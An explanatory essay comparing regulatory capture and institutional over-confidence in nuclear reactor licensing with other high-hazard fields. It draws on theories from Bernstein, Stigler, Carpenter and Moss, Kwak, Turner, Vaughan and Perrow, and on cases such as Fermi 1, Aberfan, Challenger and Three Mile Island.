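# Regulatory capture and institutional over-confidence: nuclear safety compared with other high-hazard fields

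## How reactor safety is regulated, and what capture and over-confidence mean

Regulatory capture is a regulator's persistent tendency to serve the industry it oversees at the expense of the public it is meant to protect. Institutional over-confidence is an organisation's official trust in a safety claim beyond what the evidence supports. A safety claim is a statement by an operator or regulator that a system is safe enough, with the reasons for it. Both problems have occurred in industries where accidents are rare but very damaging, such as nuclear power, aviation, offshore drilling and finance. Nuclear power has the fullest record because governments have licensed reactors since the 1950s, much of the paperwork is public, and long inquiries followed the severe accidents. Scholars who worry about other dangerous technologies, lately including artificial intelligence, therefore often start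 with nuclear power.

Regulatory capture and over-confidence can look identical from outside. Suppose a regulator approves a plant that later fails, and someone then finds a memo that warned of the failure. The regulator may have ignored the memo to spare the company, which is capture, or its engineers may have believed the memo was wrong, which is over-confidence. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how reactors are licensed.

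### Who writes the safety analysis, and who checks it

A vendor, such as the American company Westinghouse, designs the reactor and sells it to a utility, which runs it. A regulator decides whether the utility may build and operate the reactor. In the United States, this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five commissioners and a large technical staff. Another part of government usually has the job of getting reactors built. In the United States, this is mainly the Department of Energy.

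The applicant supplies the safety analysis, which describes the plant, lists the accidents considered and calculates what would happen in each. NRC staff review the calculations, send back questions and decide whether the plant meets the rules. This division of labour makes sense because the vendor has the drawings and test data, but it also means that regulators first learn about most risks from a document written by an applicant who wants the licence.

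Two further checks supplement the staff review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of independent experts that Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act, advises the commissioners on reactor hazards. Members of the public can also contest an application at a hearing. The NRC is now changing both to meet the licensing deadlines in Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. A November 2026 rule focuses the committee's work on novel designs and the most safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Another is intended to let most hearings finish in about a year, partly by starting them while the staff are still reviewing the application (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In July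 the agency proposed a much larger rewrite of its licensing rules, which runs to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

### Cooling, barriers and the accident a plant must survive

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments already in the fuel are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This heat is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown and about half a per cent a day later, which in a large reactor is still enough to boil away around twenty tonnes of water an hour. If nothing replaces that water, the fuel overheats and eventually melts. Keeping water on the fuel for days after shutdown is harder than stopping the reaction, because it usually takes pumps, pipes and electricity, all of which can fail.

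Engineers use defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that no single failure releases radioactive material. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* counts the sealed metal tubes around the fuel as the first barrier; outside them are the steel reactor vessel and then the containment building. The idea dates from the start of the industry. In March 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told Congress that public safety depended on recognising all the accidents that could release unsafe amounts of radioactivity, making them acceptably unlikely, and using containment and isolation to protect people if one happened anyway, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). The first step is difficult because nobody can know that a list of possible accidents is complete.

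Early reactor engineers had almost no accident record to learn from and no method for calculating the odds of an accident. They picked the worst accident they thought credible, called the design-basis accident, and required the plant to withstand it. In the classic version, the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks, and outside power and the most important single pump or generator fail at the same moment. An applicant must show that back-up systems would keep the fuel cool enough and that the containment would withstand the burst of steam. Anything worse is "beyond design basis", and the basic design rules do not require the plant to survive it.

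The legal standard depends on the same judgement. In 1954 Congress called for "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define the term. The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its rules provides such protection, though it can demand more if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard. This presumption is only as reliable as the rules, which depend on what people thought credible when they wrote them, perhaps decades earlier.

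### Putting a number on the risk

From the 1970s regulators had a second tool, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates accident frequency from the failure rates of parts and the ways those failures combine. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC, describe PRA as essentially a way of modelling systems, and accept that real accidents naturally raise questions about its usefulness.

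PRA results are given per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the fuel. Large release frequency is the expected number that release a large amount of radioactivity outside the plant. It should be lower, because the containment must also fail or leak.

The US goals are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 1,000,000 for a large release. A hundred reactors that exactly met both would have, on average, one core-damage accident a century and one large release every ten thousand years. The release figure began in 1986 as a guideline for NRC staff to examine. The core-damage figure followed in 1990 as what the commissioners called a "very useful subsidiary benchmark", but in the same decision they ruled out using such numbers as licensing requirements because the uncertainties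 in PRA were too large. The NRC never defined "large release". Its staff worked on a definition for several years and gave up in 1993, with the commissioners' approval.

The two goals do not quite fit together either. In 1990 the commissioners accepted, for new designs, a one-in-ten chance that containment would fail once the core was damaged. Multiply that by the core-damage benchmark:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-1} = 10^{-5}$$

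The result is ten times the release guideline. This may matter less than it seems, because the staff later found the guideline far stricter than the NRC's underlying health objectives, which limit the added risk of death near a plant to 0.1 per cent of the risk people already face from other causes. Industry designers were meanwhile aiming for a core damage risk of 1 in 100,000, which would close the gap. The commissioners applauded that target but declined to require it.

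One could read that refusal as a favour to the industry or as a sensible reluctance to write an unreliable number into law. The decision alone is not enough to tell which reading is right. Most of the evidence about nuclear regulators is ambiguous in the same way, starting with the evidence about the first American one.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Until 1975 the United States had no separate nuclear regulator. When Congress opened nuclear power to commercial development in 1954, it made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. The AEC also developed and tested nuclear weapons, and weapons and promotion took most of its attention and resources, according to *Containing the Atom*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) reprinted history. The NRC's *Our History* says that regulation in those years aimed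 to protect the public without requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry's growth, and concedes that this was hard to achieve.

The problem appeared early, at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) raised concerns about the project in a report, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) withheld from its congressional oversight committee and from the governor of Michigan. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the agency was still reviewing the application. The AEC then issued a "conditional" construction permit. This account comes from Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that favours new reactors, so it is unlikely to be biased against nuclear power.

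The AEC tried to separate the two jobs internally. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different location in 1963. But as reactor orders increased, the regulatory staff's caseload grew roughly sevenfold between 1965 and 1970, while the staff grew by about half. Critics said the rules on reactor safety, siting and radiation were too weak. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies.

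The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), cited growing criticism that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a basic conflict between regulating and promoting nuclear power. It also complained that the regulatory side was "weak and undernourished". In 1969 regulation received $9 million of the $239 million for regulating and developing civilian reactors, or 3.8 per cent. By 1974 it received $54 million of $386 million, or 14 per cent, and 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff worked in regulation. Over those five years the number of plants in operation, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 247. The regulators had no research arm of their own. An office on the AEC's management side ran their safety research, and contractors carried it out, mostly in AEC facilities.

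Congress abolished the AEC in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, finding it in the public interest to separate licensing from the agency's other functions, with adequate resources for each. The energy shortage of 1973 strongly influenced the timing. President Nixon wanted a single agency for energy research and pressed Congress to act quickly, so the Act was only partly a judgement on the AEC's conduct. President Ford signed it in October 1974, and the NRC began work the following January. A new research agency started alongside it and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, as Wellock and Boyle recount in *Atomic Fission* (2025).

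In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support a commercial application with analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Applicants must still show that they comply with NRC requirements and identify differences from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety, and the NRC still evaluates safety for itself, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). How well it can do so will depend on whether its staff have the time and skill to challenge the analyses.

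### Telling capture, over-confidence and weakness apart

Suppose a riverside nuclear plant's licence depends on the claim that no flood will top its five-metre wall. One hydrologist has estimated that an eight-metre flood is possible, but the regulator approves the wall.

The regulator may be captured and know the risk. Its managers believe the eight-metre estimate but leave it out of the file because a higher wall would cost the utility too much. Or the regulator may be honest and wrong. Its staff owe the utility nothing and check every calculation, but they dismiss the estimate because sixty years of river records contain no such flood, without considering how little sixty years can reveal about rare floods. It can also be both captured and wrong. Officials who want the plant to open sincerely find the hydrologist unpersuasive, but would have given more consideration to an estimate that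 suited them. I expect this case would be the hardest to prove, since the files would contain neither a lie nor an obvious blunder.

A regulator that was neither captured nor over-confident would take the eight-metre estimate seriously, then either order a higher wall or openly accept the remaining risk and explain why. The river might still flood the plant. A benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year allows for some accidents, so an accident does not by itself prove capture or over-confidence.

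Capture and over-confidence need different remedies. Stricter rules on independence would help against managers who hide what they know, but they would do little for the honest regulator with sixty years of records, who needs somebody with the standing to challenge the claim.

Real evidence is seldom as clear as the river example. *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Thomas Wellock's history of reactor risk, quotes a remark by AEC Commissioner James Ramey from 1973, when the agency was preparing its first big study of accident probabilities. Ramey said he would oppose publishing the study if it showed even one death. He was plainly guarding the industry's reputation, but he might have doubted that reactors were safe, or been sure they were and expected the public to misread the number. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that a former head of India's Atomic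 Energy Commission put the chance of a nuclear accident there at "1-in-infinity". Raju thinks it likely that the industry and policy-makers privately know such figures to be unreliable, because the industry does not trust them when it comes to who pays for an accident. That is suggestive, but a company could believe an accident almost impossible and still refuse a liability that would bankrupt it.

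Capture also requires that the public lose something. A regulator that drops a costly rule that did not improve safety helps the industry without harming anyone. In 1990, when a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required, the NRC's commissioners said that this might or might not reflect excessive conservatism in the rules. Faster licensing in 2026 is therefore capture only if the dropped steps were catching safety problems.

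A regulator can also fail because it is weak, without being captured or over-confident. One with too few engineers may accept the five-metre wall because nobody has time to check it, and one without legal power may see the danger but be unable to act. The NRC's backfitting rule is an example of a legal limit. Beyond what adequate protection requires, the agency can order changes at an existing plant only if they substantially increase safety and the increase justifies the cost. A rough way to tell weakness from capture is to give the regulator more money and authority. A weak regulator should then start finding problems, while a captured one has little reason to. The test is imperfect, since an industry can lobby to keep its regulator poor, and a regulator that cannot run its own calculations may come to believe the applicant's. In 1974 the AEC had both a conflict of interest and an under-resourced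 regulatory staff, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to its leniency.

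## Theories of regulatory capture and attempts to measure it

### How agencies age

The first well-known theory of capture describes agencies that start tough and soften, whereas the AEC was lenient from the start. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulators go through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. During gestation, public anger about some abuse builds for years until legislators pass a law. The young agency has a sense of mission but little experience, and it faces companies with good lawyers just as the public loses interest, believing the law has solved the problem. A mature agency has few supporters outside the industry, so it avoids fights, follows precedent and starts to treat the industry's health as its own responsibility. In old age it mostly protects existing firms, until a scandal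 or disaster starts the cycle again.

An 1892 letter partly inspired Bernstein. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to side more with the railroads as it aged and so become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. But Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that it contains only a prediction by one interested observer and is not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

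The AEC also had to promote reactors, so it never went through the crusading early stage of Bernstein's life cycle. The NRC fits the cycle better, since it grew out of years of complaints about the AEC. But Bernstein's stages have no fixed length. If the NRC is still strict after fifty years, it may not have reached the later stages yet, so it is hard to say what record would count against the theory. Bernstein also leaves unexplained why the public loses interest while the industry does not.

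### Why ten firms can outbid millions of people

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can supply both in exchange for favourable rules. Voters are poorly placed to stop the deal because they vote rarely and on many issues at once, so it is seldom worth their while to study any single rule.

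Suppose a rule would cost each of ten firms $20 million a year and save each of 100 million people $5 a year. Each firm would have far more at stake than each person.

$$\text{Cost to the firms: } 10 \times \$20\text{ million} = \$200\text{ million}$$

$$\text{Saving to the public: } 100\text{ million} \times \$5 = \$500\text{ million}$$

The rule's benefits exceed its costs by $300 million a year. A firm that spends $1 million to defeat it breaks even if the spending raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, because 5 per cent of $20 million is $1 million. A citizen who spends a dollar's worth of time defending the rule, perhaps three minutes, would have to raise its chance of survival by 20 points to break even, which almost nobody can do. The firms might therefore spend $10 million between them while the public spends almost nothing.

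Each firm would still prefer the other nine to pay. Someone who has not contributed is easy to notice among ten firms but not among 100 million people. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups solve this problem, and only conjectured that more concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying.

The imbalance is probably worse in reactor safety, where the $5 would be the average value of a slightly smaller chance of an accident that most people will never experience, and nobody would receive it as a refund. But a severe accident can suddenly draw the attention of millions of people, and opponents of nuclear power have organised well enough to contest licences. This is consistent with Stigler's account, in which an industry has more trouble getting its way when the people who would pay for a rule can act together.

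Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to hold back a new competitor. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances (and so competed less with trucks), and where the highways were good. All three effects were statistically significant and in the expected direction. Texas and Louisiana protected the railroads especially blatantly, limiting trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railroad stations but allowing 14,000 pounds if they served only one and so did not compete with the railroad.

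Stigler's second test went less well. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had many members and if they were concentrated in cities. Over half the coefficients were not significant, and many of those had the wrong sign. Stigler called the results "not robust" and blamed crude data. He may be right, but the results are weak evidence for a claim about regulation in general. A ProMarket reassessment for the article's fiftieth anniversary puts overclaiming first among the article's five weaknesses.

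Stigler's theory also doesn't fit nuclear safety neatly, because he was mostly concerned with industries that want more regulation to keep out competitors. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. People who worry about reactors usually fear that the industry will get less regulation than the public needs. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture" and think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about it. Both kinds could exist in nuclear power. A slow and expensive licensing process might suit companies whose plants are already running, so nuclear regulators could be too strict, as some critics say, and still be influenced by the industry.

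Testing a theory of capture that can explain both lax and strict rules requires evidence about who wanted which rules. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

### Information, jobs and outlook

In the exchange Stigler described, companies deal with politicians, who write the laws and can pressure agencies. Companies can also influence a regulator more directly, often without offering anything.

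Regulators can be captured through their dependence on applicants for information. A reviewer who doubts a cooling calculation in an applicant's safety analysis needs test data, a computer model and perhaps several months to check it. If the agency cannot provide these, the reviewer can only send the applicant another question, which the applicant will answer using the same model. After a few rounds, the reviewer must either accept the answer or hold up the project without a calculation to justify the delay. The reviewer usually accepts the answer, even though no one has offered a bribe or made a threat.

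Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes two versions of this dependence on industry information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses "information capture" for cases where companies exploit American agencies' duty to consider every submission by overwhelming staff with complicated material. Nicholas Bagley, also a legal scholar, points out that an agency acting in good faith can become just as dependent if it lacks the means to review the industry's information sceptically. A bigger technical staff would help in both cases, which makes information dependence hard to distinguish from a lack of capacity.

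The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, could weaken or strengthen oversight. An inspector who hopes for an industry job may go easy on a likely employer. This needs no agreement, because the inspector can see which former colleagues got good jobs and how they had behaved. It is therefore harder to police than bribery, which requires a bargain that someone might report. An inspector who came from the industry may also still hold its assumptions. But companies might hire former regulators for their skill, which could make inspectors more thorough because the best way to get a job would be to find problems that others miss.

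Kwak is mainly interested in what he calls cultural capture, in which regulators side with industry even though they take no bribes and want no industry job. He explains it by people's tendency to trust members of their own group, defer to those with higher status, and avoid upsetting people they will meet again. Each tendency has some experimental support. Swiss officer trainees in randomly formed platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders. In another experiment, researchers awarded some players a "star", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but effectively at random, and other players then offered those players more money in a bargaining game. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of colleagues who sat behind them and could watch, but only if they often shared shifts.

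None of these people were regulators, and it is unclear how large the effects would be in a licensing office. Kwak does describe a telling incident from 2010, when staff setting up a new American consumer-finance agency visited a large financial company. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the company's existing regulator, thinking she or he was one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

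The same thing could easily happen in nuclear power. Few people can understand a core-cooling analysis, and many of those who can will have trained alongside the engineers at the vendor or the utility. They are likely to share a sense of which accidents are worth worrying about and which are far-fetched. If that shared sense is wrong, the regulator will have picked up its over-confidence from the industry. Cultural capture is therefore the most direct link between capture and over-confidence. Shared identity does not always favour industry, though. Kwak notes that people often join an environmental agency because they want to protect the environment from companies.

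### What an accusation of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. They define it as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who calls an agency captured should therefore do three things:

- Say what the public interest required, in a form specific enough for someone to show that it is mistaken.
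- Show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Many accusations of capture do not address intent. Companies rarely leave a record of trying to get the public a worse deal, so accusers point to the motive instead. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The argument is a reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough either, because it may have benefited by accident or because the policy was good for everyone. A rule that prevents reactor accidents, for example, helps every company that owns a reactor. Carpenter and Moss think the strongest American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, but even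 there they find proof of industry intent and effect elusive.

The public interest can be just as difficult to establish. Kwak examines how American bank regulators loosened their rules in the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. He doubts the crisis was a fluke, but concludes that it is hard to prove the policies were clearly against the public interest, given what people could have known at the time. A sensible risk can turn out badly, and there were plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper. The same problem arises after a reactor accident. If a river topped a plant's five-metre flood wall, anyone alleging capture would have to show that the regulator should have required a higher one, given the flood estimates and costs it had when it approved the plant.

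In the Fermi 1 case, the AEC kept its advisers' concerns from Congress and issued a permit despite them. One can fairly easily argue that the public interest required disclosure and that the AEC did the opposite. But the AEC also promoted nuclear power, so it had its own reasons to want the reactor built. Meeting the test for capture would require letters or minutes showing that the company pushed for the secrecy or the permit and that the pressure worked.

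Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, and they apply it to cultural capture too. If engineers at the regulator and the utility think alike because they went to the same universities, Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless companies had deliberately cultivated the shared outlook. Their standard seems right for assigning blame but is less useful for preventing accidents, since a regulator that favours the industry out of habit can approve the same unsafe design as one that a company has spent years influencing.

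In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully concedes that cultural capture is hard to identify, because every regulatory decision has more causes than are needed to explain it. He had argued in 2014 that ignoring cultural capture for that reason would be a mistake, since rules that guard only against bribery and similar practices leave regulators open to every other kind of influence. This is a good argument for precautions, but it is not evidence that any particular agency is captured.

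Capture also comes in degrees. The invented rule described earlier costs ten firms $200 million and saves the public $500 million. If the firms get it weakened so that it costs them $60 million and saves the public $200 million, the public has lost a lot, but the rule still has a net benefit of $140 million a year. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture and suspect it is fairly common. Under strong capture, having no rule would be better, as when the firms still spend $60 million, mostly on paperwork, and the public saves only $10 million. Economists in Stigler's tradition have tended to recommend deregulation as the cure, but scrapping a safety rule that an industry has severely weakened would remove whatever protection is left. Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the rule instead.

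Yackee (2013), in *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, reserves the word capture for cases where outsiders *control* an agency's decisions rather than just influence them. By that standard, even a regulator that often gives way to utilities might not be captured. Scholars who define capture differently will also disagree about how common it is, even when they use the same data.

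### Counting bribes and job moves

Corruption is the easiest form of industry influence to recognise. Prompted by a Japanese inquiry that had blamed regulatory capture for the Fukushima accident, the international-relations scholar Richard Tanter reviewed corruption incidents in the nuclear industry worldwide during 2012 and 2013. His *After Fukushima* (2013) found serious cases in countries that export nuclear technology, including Russia, China and the United States, and in several that import it. Tanter concluded that national regulation was inadequate and international regulation almost completely ineffective.

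The cases show that supervision has not kept corruption out of nuclear power, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is. A survey of known incidents doesn't count the contracts and inspections in which nothing improper happened, so it cannot show a rate. It also finds more cases in countries where prosecutors and journalists are good at their jobs, so a country with many known cases may be less corrupt than one with none.

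Corruption also differs from capture. A supplier can corrupt a utility by bribing its purchasing manager without the regulator knowing. In an earlier article, *Nuclear corruption 2012 to date*, Tanter wrote that outsiders often do not know enough to judge whether a case affected reactors. He was more worried about a bribery scandal at Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the country's reactor operator, because it raised serious questions about the reliability of equipment supplied as a result of the bribes. Limits on where regulators can work after they leave would not prevent this kind of bribery.

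Job moves between regulators and industry are legal and usually public, but there is little data on whether they distort regulators' decisions. In finance, Kwak cites a count of 148 former employees of American financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. This shows that regulators' staff move into lobbying, but not that anybody made a worse decision because of it. *Corruption and the Revolving Door* (2014), a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, argues that researchers should look for decisions that past or future jobs have distorted in ways that harm the public. It also argues that people who think the evidence has come down firmly against the revolving door are overstating it. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, likewise describes the worry as resting largely on anecdote, though researchers have begun to assemble proper data.

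Data on nuclear regulators are poorer still. There are many stories about individual careers, but no study seems to connect job moves to what inspectors or licensing staff decided. A useful study would record what each inspector found at each plant and where the inspector worked next. It would compare inspectors of the same plant, because one who reports few problems may have been assigned a well-run plant. Until someone does this, claims that the revolving door does or does not influence nuclear regulation are mostly guesses.

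### Is a sympathetic inspector a captured one?

The closest thing to such a study is Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), which used data on the attitudes, careers and enforcement practices of Australian nursing-home inspectors. It found three distinct attitudes rather than a single trait of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes faced in meeting the standards, and not being tough about enforcement. An inspector who scored high on one did not necessarily score high on the others.

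These attitudes were also related to the revolving door in different ways. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Identification and sympathy were not predicted by a past industry job, but they were predicted by hoping for a future one. This fits the theory that people try to please prospective employers, although the causation might run the other way, since inspectors who already like the industry have more reason to want to work in it.

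Most importantly, neither the attitudes nor the career variables did much to explain how toughly inspectors enforced the rules. An inspector could sympathize with managers and still cite them for a violation. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on fixed loyalties acquired during a career, and that restricting movement between the industry and the regulator is a flawed policy. If they are right, an agency that screens out applicants with industry experience loses expertise with little reduction in capture.

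They did find that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave. This should worry an agency, because it could become more lenient over the years without any inspector changing their mind. That would be a simpler explanation of Bernstein's ageing regulator than a loss of mission. The reason the tougher inspectors left matters a great deal. They may have been frustrated with lenient managers, or companies may have hired them because they were good.

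These findings about nursing homes apply to reactors only to a limited extent. Poor care harms residents regularly and visibly, so inspectors who are too lenient see the results. A nuclear inspector can be too lenient for an entire career without a serious accident, so there is less to stop sympathy from leading to bad decisions.

An inspector's sympathy for the industry can also be useful. Suppose two inspectors find the same worn seal on a reactor's cooling pump. One issues a formal violation. The other, who used to work at a plant, knows that a new seal takes three weeks to arrive and lets the reactor keep running if the staff check the pump every day. In a survey of attitudes, the former plant worker would probably be rated as sympathetic. But the quality of the decision depends on whether a daily check would catch a failing seal in time, which is an engineering question. The plant's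 staff may also be more willing to tell this inspector about the next problem. The legal scholar Reiss (2012) argues that close ties between regulators and industry can serve the public, and that evidence is needed to determine when they do.

One way to get that evidence is to have a second team with no ties to the plants re-inspect a random sample and count what the regular inspectors had missed, much as researchers later did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. If sympathetic inspectors missed no more than their colleagues, their sympathy would appear to do no harm. At a reactor, however, a second team would be good at finding worn seals but much worse at finding a hazard that its members had also learned to regard as impossible.

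## Theories of why organisations believe their own safety claims

### Warnings left in a drawer

The British sociologist Barry Turner was one of the first people to study how a whole organisation comes to regard a hazard as impossible. In the 1970s he read public inquiry reports on British disasters and noticed that the disasters had been developing for years before they killed anyone. He called those years the incubation period. An organisation begins with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions based on them. Events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misread them until something triggers the disaster.

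*Barry Turner*, a retrospective article, quotes Turner's reasons why nobody notices the danger. People concentrate on a familiar danger and miss a bigger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information gets stuck in one part of a large organisation. Official precautions go out of date, so ignoring them looks normal. People are slow to fear the worst, even when things have begun to go wrong. Some of this is unavoidable, because a company cannot have every employee think about everything. Turner observed that organisations coordinate their decision-makers partly by getting them to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration".

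Turner's strongest example is the disaster at Aberfan, a mining village in Wales. On the morning of 21 October 1966, a tip of colliery waste slid down the mountain and buried the junior school. It killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Springs under the tip had turned the waste to liquid, according to the British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*.

The National Coal Board, the state company that ran the mines, had plenty of warning. *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016) lists earlier slides from the official tribunal's report. In 1939 about 180,000 tons of waste slid across a main road five miles from Aberfan. An engineer then wrote a sensible memorandum on sliding tips, which lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965. In 1944 a tip at Aberfan slid about 500 metres. Tip 7, which later buried the school, slipped in 1963. Two witnesses who had used a dead tree as a marker judged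 that the foot of the tip moved forward 20 to 30 feet in the six months before the disaster.

Nearly all the witnesses still said it had never occurred to them that a slide could reach the village. Mining people thought of danger as something underground, and Britain had no law on the safety of tips. The tribunal blamed "decent men, led astray by foolishness or by ignorance", as quoted in a UK government summary. That verdict describes over-confidence. Capture had little to do with it, since no regulator had a clear duty to check tips. But the Board disputed the 1963 slip until the 66th day of the hearings, which looks more like self-protection. Turner recognised that powerful organisations can decide which hazards officially count, and that this influences what everyone else knows.

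Turner's method is limited because inquiries examine only systems that failed. If ninety out of a hundred safe collieries also had a forgotten warning memorandum, finding one after a disaster would explain very little. This objection is weaker for Aberfan than for most cases, because two of the warnings were earlier slides on the same mountainside.

### Challenger and the damage that became normal

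Unlike people at Aberfan, who mostly failed to look at the warnings, the engineers who worked on the space shuttle *Challenger* studied theirs carefully and still accepted the risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how they came to accept it.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, it eroded one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worked out how much erosion a ring could survive. The damage was well below that limit and each joint had a back-up ring, so they judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with similar or worse damage, the engineers could point to the earlier ones as precedents. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people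 gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad followed the last time.

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. This was weaker evidence than it seemed. A rocket that failed on one flight in twenty would have a good chance of such a record:

$$0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$$

The night before *Challenger*'s launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold would stiffen the boosters' O-rings and recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, partly because an O-ring had also leaked on a warm day, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later compared all the earlier flights, including those without O-ring damage. O-rings had been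 damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol had these figures before the launch but had not compared them.

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's own procedures and had documented each decision to accept the damage. Many people had assumed that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Ansell notes in *Disaster Incubation* that Vaughan also blamed "structural secrecy", in which dividing an organisation into compartments keeps information from people who need it. In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure also mattered because it changed how much proof people demanded. On the last night the engineers had to show that launching was unsafe, when normally they would have had to show that it was safe.

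John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, thinks Vaughan's evidence supports another reading. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer 2019) points out that complex machines always differ a little from predictions, so engineers could not have known in advance which differences mattered. This is a fair defence of the decision in 1981 but a much weaker one for 1986, because the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned managers in writing in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill the crew.

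### Accidents that nobody could have pictured

Turner and Vaughan both describe warnings that somebody could have acted on. Charles Perrow, another American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents give no useful warning. They happen in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that separate failures can combine in ways nobody expects. Tight coupling means that each failure quickly affects other parts, so people have little time to understand what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

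Perrow's main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents* sets out step by step. Two pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from seals and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but workers had closed the valves in front of them during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two warning lights. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open. The control-room light showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. All of this took thirteen seconds. The operators, following their procedures, then reduced the flow of emergency water because an instrument suggested that the system was getting too full.

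None of these failures was remarkable on its own. The trouble is the number of ways in which ordinary failures can combine. A plant with 1,000 important parts has about 166 million possible combinations of three:

$$\frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 166\text{ million}$$

If each combination had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a serious accident, the plant would have such an accident about every six years. Most combinations are harmless, so the real accident rate is far lower, but no design team can examine every combination.

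Back-up systems can hide this problem. Suppose each of two emergency pumps fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together one time in 10,000. But if a maintenance crew leaves both sets of valves shut one time in 1,000, the true risk is about ten times higher. An organisation with a second pump may therefore be much too confident.

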